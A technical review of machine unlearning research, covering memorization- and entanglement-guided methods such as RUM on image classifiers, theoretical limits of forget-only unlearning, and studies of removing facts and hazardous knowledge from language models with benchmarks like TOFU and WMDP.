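Binary accuracy is the share of training passes after which the model classified the example correctly. Like the C-proxy, it is high for examples that the model learns early, so it correlates negatively with memorization. Holdout retraining trains the finished model further on the test set and measures how much its predictions on each training example change. It tracks memorization less closely, but an operator can compute it for an existing model, whereas the C-proxy requires records from the original training run. Loss curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error changes around an example, takes longer to compute than retraining the model, so using it would cancel the time that unlearning is meant to save.

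Zhao and Triantafillou then ran refinement-only RUM with four methods on three datasets, using the C-proxy, binary accuracy and holdout retraining. RUM had a higher ToW than unlearning the whole forget set at once in all 36 comparisons. They also calculated ToW-MIA, which replaces the difference in forget-set accuracy with the MIA gap. That score rose in 32 comparisons and fell in four. Two of the four were for Fine-tune on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 0.880 to 0.857 with the C-proxy and from 0.868 to 0.861 with binary accuracy. These drops are within the margin of error, as is any benefit from RUM.

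The follow-up reports that some proxies did better than true memorization scores. But each proxy determined which photographs were in the forget set as well as how to split them, so these results aren't directly comparable. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model correctly classified 62.9% of the holdout-retraining set but only 50.4% of the C-proxy set, so the original model had less to unlearn for the holdout-retraining set.

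Whether RUM saves time depends on the size of the problem. Refinement-only RUM takes about twice as long as using the same method once. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ took 376 seconds and the C-proxy another 73, for a total of 449 seconds, more than the 427 needed to retrain. On CIFAR-100, the same two steps took 774 and 509 seconds, together about a fifth of the 6,255 needed to retrain. An operator can compute the proxy once and reuse it for later requests. None of these timings includes the search for good settings.

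### How typical were the forget sets?

The forget sets in these experiments were a third unmemorized, a third half-memorized and a third highly memorized, which is close to ideal for a procedure that separates examples by memorization. Zhao and colleagues note that the vast majority of training examples have low memorization scores, so a random request would contain far fewer photographs that need special treatment. They expected real requests to be mixed, but they didn't run RUM on a random request.

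The benefit may shrink when unlearning requests are repeated. Zhao and Triantafillou used NegGrad+ to unlearn 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in each of five consecutive rounds, each time taking new extremes from what remained. Refinement raised ToW from 0.771 to 0.901 in the first round, but only from 0.890 to 0.893 in the fifth. Earlier rounds had removed most of the highly memorized photographs, leaving less variation for the split to use. The five rounds removed a third of the training set, which few real operators would do. When Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou removed only 3,000 photographs in total, over five or ten smaller requests, performance on vision transformers stayed roughly stable.

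Tuning is a more serious obstacle to using RUM in practice. As in the difficulty experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a retrained model to guide their choice of settings, this time at every step. Nobody has measured how much worse RUM would perform without that guidance.

### Could RUM work without the retained data?

RUM also assumes that the operator still has the rest of the training data. All four methods in the main comparison train on it. On the 3,000 most memorized CIFAR-10 photographs, NegGrad, which uses only the forget set, scored 0.325, compared with 0.661 for NegGrad+, which also trains on the remaining data.

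In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that for some learning algorithms this is not a fault of the method. They consider an unlearner that receives only the trained model and the examples to remove. Their simplest case is a learner that takes points on a line, some labelled positive, and returns the position of the leftmost positive point as its threshold.

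Suppose one dataset has positive points at 20, 21 and 800, and another has them at 20, 700 and 800. Both produce the same model, a threshold of 20. Retraining without the point at 20 would give a threshold of 21 for the first dataset and 700 for the second. But the unlearner receives the same model and the same deleted point in both cases, so it can't determine which threshold is right.

The general theorem extends this to N datasets that all produce the same model but need N clearly different models after the same deletion. The unlearner's output follows a single probability distribution, which has to cover all N targets. If its distance from retraining is at most ε, it must place a probability of at least about e^(−ε) near each target. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so when other errors are negligible,

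ε ≥ ln N

With 100 such datasets, ε is at least 4.6, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 100. Radić and colleagues show that for the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no fixed ε can hold for every dataset unless the unlearner also spoils models that need no change. This is true even when the request is to unlearn a single example.

They then calculate how much a model would have to store for such unlearning. For n points drawn from N possible positions, there are datasets on which the ordinary threshold carries log(N/n) bits of information about the data. Nearly exact unlearning for any request to delete up to m points, where m is at most half of n, takes about m × log(N/n) bits. With 1,000 points and 1,024,000 positions, the threshold carries 10 bits, while allowing for up to 100 deletions takes about 1,000 bits, because the model has to store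 the points that would become the new threshold after each possible deletion.

Radić and colleagues call this stored information "memorization" and measure it as the mutual information between the model and the whole dataset, or how much one could learn about the data by inspecting the model. The memorization score, by contrast, concerns a single example. The finding that memorized examples are harder to unlearn is therefore consistent with the finding that a model must memorize more to unlearn without the retained data.

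The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, so it doesn't rule out success in particular cases. For example, RUM's "do nothing" step needs no retained data and works when a retrained model would give the same answers as the original, though not when the aim is to remove knowledge that the model could also get from other examples. Some methods generate artificial data to replace the missing retain set, and others save summaries during training. It is not yet known whether large neural networks already store enough about their training data for an unlearner to use.

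## Do the findings apply to language models and dangerous knowledge?

Zhao and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They mention harmful information as a reason to study unlearning, but none of their experiments involved any, and they left adapting RUM to language models for future work. Other researchers' experiments suggest that entanglement makes unlearning harder in language models too. The memorization finding is harder to apply because the memorization score is calculated for one training example at a time, while a developer worried about dangerous knowledge wants to remove facts that the model may have learned from many documents.

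### Removing examples and removing knowledge

Suppose 200 web pages mention that the lighthouse in Port Elsby, an invented town, is green. A language model trained on all of them gives the right colour 98% of the time. If the developer leaves out any one page, the model learns the colour from the other 199 and is still right 98% of the time. Each page therefore has a memorization score of about zero, and the best-scoring version of RUM applied no unlearning to examples with scores that low.

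If the owner of one page asks for its removal, doing nothing is correct, because a retrained model would know the colour too.

If all 200 owners ask for their pages to be removed, leaving the model unchanged is a mistake. A model retrained without any of the pages might guess correctly 10% of the time. The original model's accuracy on the forget set would be 88 points higher, so its tug-of-war (ToW) score could be at most 0.12. The memorization scores are still near zero, because each one measures the effect of leaving out a single page while the others stay. This problem did not arise on CIFAR-10, where a model retrained without the least memorized photographs still had thousands of similar ones to learn from.

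Now suppose the town council wants all knowledge of the lighthouse's colour removed from the model. Even retraining without the 200 pages might not be enough, since the model may still learn from another page that the lighthouse matches the harbour's green gates. An unlearned model can therefore match the retrained one perfectly without meeting the council's request.

### Has anyone tried RUM on a language model?

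Nobody appears to have published a trial of RUM on a language model. Zhao and colleagues' later tests on vision transformers also used images. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* lists the lack of evidence from language models among RUM's limitations.

The most closely related work is by two of RUM's authors. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024) argues that an unlearning method should treat each passage of text according to how strongly the model has memorized it. "Memorization" has a different meaning here, because the paper is concerned with models that reproduce passages word for word. A model that cannot recite a page about the lighthouse may still answer correctly when asked its colour.

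*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting* also proposes a method, EGUP, which varies the strength of unlearning by entanglement. It compares each forget example's embedding with the average embedding of the retain set and applies stronger unlearning to the least similar examples. (The abstract describes the reverse, but the algorithm and the explanation in the text both match this description.) The rationale is that if the retained data contains a paraphrase of a forget example, a model retrained on that data would still learn the fact, so there is little to unlearn. Entanglement can therefore increase the risk of collateral damage while reducing how much the model has to change.

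The paper tested EGUP on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can fine-tune a model on data that leaves some of them out and use that as the retrained model. "Forget quality" measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one, with 1 as the ideal. When 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, adding EGUP to the strongest existing method raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 on a small model, Phi-1.5, and from below 0.001 to 0.96 on LLaMA2-7B. Adding it to plain gradient ascent left forget quality at about 0.00001 on both. EGUP also uses another language model to estimate how a retrained model would answer, and penalizes forgetting beyond that point, so these gains can't be credited to the entanglement weighting alone.

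### Paraphrased facts and shared passages

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) asked whether the way a model learns a fact affects how hard the fact is to unlearn. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts, including 862 about the families and lives of 100 fictitious people. The models learned each fact from one sentence, from three paraphrases, or from paragraphs that gave all the facts about one person. The researchers then tried to make the models unlearn 100 random facts.

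They used two main methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, as NegGrad does for images. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit on the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Wu and colleagues ran each method at a range of strengths and tested the models on wordings they had not seen. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost wanted and unwanted knowledge at the same rate, and higher scores are better:

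| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vector | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three paraphrases of unwanted facts only | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Three paraphrases of retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Three paraphrases of every fact | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
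| Paragraphs mixing unwanted and retained facts | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Paragraphs with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Paraphrasing only the unwanted facts made them harder to unlearn. With these two methods, the score fell in 19 of 20 comparisons across three models and two collections of facts. Paraphrasing every fact made unlearning easier overall, though the gain was often tiny on Llama2-7B. The paraphrased facts also appeared three times as often in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition.

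Wu and colleagues present the first result as an extension of the memorization finding. They did not calculate memorization scores, however, and the paraphrased facts would probably have had lower scores, which should have made them easier to unlearn. When a model has seen three paraphrases of a fact, leaving one out of training makes little difference, so each should score lower than a sentence that is the only one to state its fact. The paraphrased facts were harder to unlearn because the researchers wanted the fact itself gone, as the council does in the lighthouse example.

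The paragraph results fit the entanglement finding better. When wanted and unwanted facts shared a paragraph, the scores were close to 0.5, so the methods destroyed both kinds of knowledge at about the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph recovered most of the loss. Unlearning everything about ten people instead of scattered facts about many also helped, raising the gradient ascent score on Llama2-7B from 0.50 to 0.56. Entanglement here means shared text, and Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the facts also had similar embeddings. The models learned these facts in fine-tuning, and knowledge from the much longer pretraining stage may behave differently.

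### Varying entanglement in the model itself

In the image experiments, entanglement and memorization rose together. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. During special training steps, biology articles could change only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off, so the rest of the network was trained to work without it. These steps made up 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, depending on the model.

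Three measures, including Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score, confirmed that biology became more separate from other topics as the share of special steps rose. Most of the change came between 40 and 60%, so the models fell into two groups of three.

The researchers then used three methods to unlearn biology from every model. WGA raises the error on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retained text. WDR trains on the retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU steers the model's internal activations towards random directions on biology text and holds them steady on other text. The researchers stopped each run soon after the model predicted biology text as badly as a model retrained without the biology articles.

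This table compares the most separated models with the ordinary one, at the same increase in error on biology:

| Method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| WDR | About 1.3 times less, with overlapping error ranges | Less, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |

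The last column covers topics close to biology that none of the methods trained on, so nothing protected them. Unlearning damaged them more than the retained topics. This matters for dangerous knowledge because a developer who wants a model to forget how pathogens spread probably still wants it to answer questions about medicine.

RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so even the fourfold difference between them is small. The model with 20% special steps did about as well as the most separated ones.

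Wybitul and colleagues point out that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models. The six models also started with different error rates, so the comparison uses each model's change from its own starting point. Their experiment is still better evidence than the image experiments that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the forget set was identical every time. The models are tiny by current standards, and the technique has to be applied during training, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

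### When more connected facts are easier to forget

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, report that the effect of entanglement can reverse depending on the unlearning method. Their framework, SKEB, maps the links within the knowledge to be forgotten, such as which Harry Potter characters appear together in the books, and gives a high score to questions that name well-connected people or places. This is different from measuring the overlap between forget and retain sets.

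Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about Harry Potter and US senators. Before unlearning, the models answered questions about better-connected facts correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, retrains the model to replace the real answers with generic ones, much as relabelling does for images. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. The other method, GA+KL, uses gradient ascent to raise the error on the unwanted text and penalizes changes elsewhere. It turned the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at −0.14 to −0.25, so the models were more likely to lose better-connected facts. They suggest that connected facts share parameters, which gradient ascent damages repeatedly.

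One experiment tested for causation by rewriting questions to name more of the people and places involved, without changing what was asked. With the rewritten questions, the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 69% for the model unlearned with WHP, but fell from 13% to 4% for the one unlearned with GA+KL. However, a question that names a specific bill instead of "the legislation" also gives a better clue, so the experiment changes more than the entanglement score.

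Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the reversal. Questions that appealed to authority had the highest average entanglement scores, yet after GA+KL they got more correct answers than the plain versions, by 5 to 17 points in all eight combinations. The negative correlation holds among questions phrased in the same style but does not predict the effect of changing the style.

The reversal means that "entangled knowledge is harder to unlearn" is too broad. A fact with many links to other unwanted facts may be easier to remove with a method that targets them together. This doesn't contradict Wybitul and colleagues, who studied links between unwanted and wanted knowledge.

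### Dangerous knowledge

The usual test for removing dangerous knowledge from language models is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, describe it as covering hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model does well if it can no longer answer these questions but keeps its general abilities. WMDP does not measure whether the model resembles one retrained without certain documents.

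A developer can also get a good result without unlearning anything. Pan and Wang's own system adds written rules about what to refuse and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge stays in the model. It refused 93 to 97% of WMDP questions and about 3% of ordinary ones.

Methods that do change the weights may also leave knowledge behind. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that what a model seems to have unlearned can return after further training. ToW does not test for this because it scores the model only once.

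Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, blame such failures on entanglement. By their estimate, an ordinary update that makes a model forget that Paris is the capital of France weakens its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. The network's computations for the two sentences are mostly the same, so the update affects both. The update also transfers poorly to the Paris fact in some other languages, with 54% of its full effect in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

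Their method, CIR, removes the shared part before calculating the update. A change to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients coming back to it. CIR finds the directions along which the activations vary most across the forget texts, known as principal components, and subtracts them:

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′ · PCᵢ) PCᵢ

Here a′ is the activation with its component along the average removed, and PCᵢ is the i-th principal component. CIR removes 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients in the same way. What remains should be specific to the unwanted fact.

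Sondej and Yang applied CIR to Llama-3.1-8B, using 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that the model answered better than chance. They stopped as soon as the model's error on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, neither of the two existing methods they compared it with lowered accuracy on these questions by more than one point, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise. They then trained all the models further on different facts from the same fields and tested them again. In this test, CIR lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better existing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

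These ratios are less informative than they look, because much of the difference comes from how little the existing method achieved. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 80 means that the existing method's lasting reduction was at most 1.25 points. In 50 other unlearning runs, reductions made before the error on retained text had risen by 0.1% survived further training, but most of those made later did not. This finding may be more useful than the ratios, because damage to other knowledge could be a warning that the unlearning won't last.

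RUM could not have sorted the texts in this experiment by memorization score, because Llama had never trained on them. Sondej and Yang created the forget set by having another language model write three short sentences for each question. Nobody had identified the documents from which Llama learned the facts.

Sondej and Yang describe several limits. Some WMDP questions are easy to guess. Among the cybersecurity questions on which accuracy recovered, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. Making a model safe in a whole field would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and experts would have to write the texts for this, which would be dangerous to publish. CIR also assumes that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant. That is reasonable for a specific fact, but Sondej and Yang expect it to fail for tendencies such as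 deceptiveness, whose representations may be common in ordinary text.
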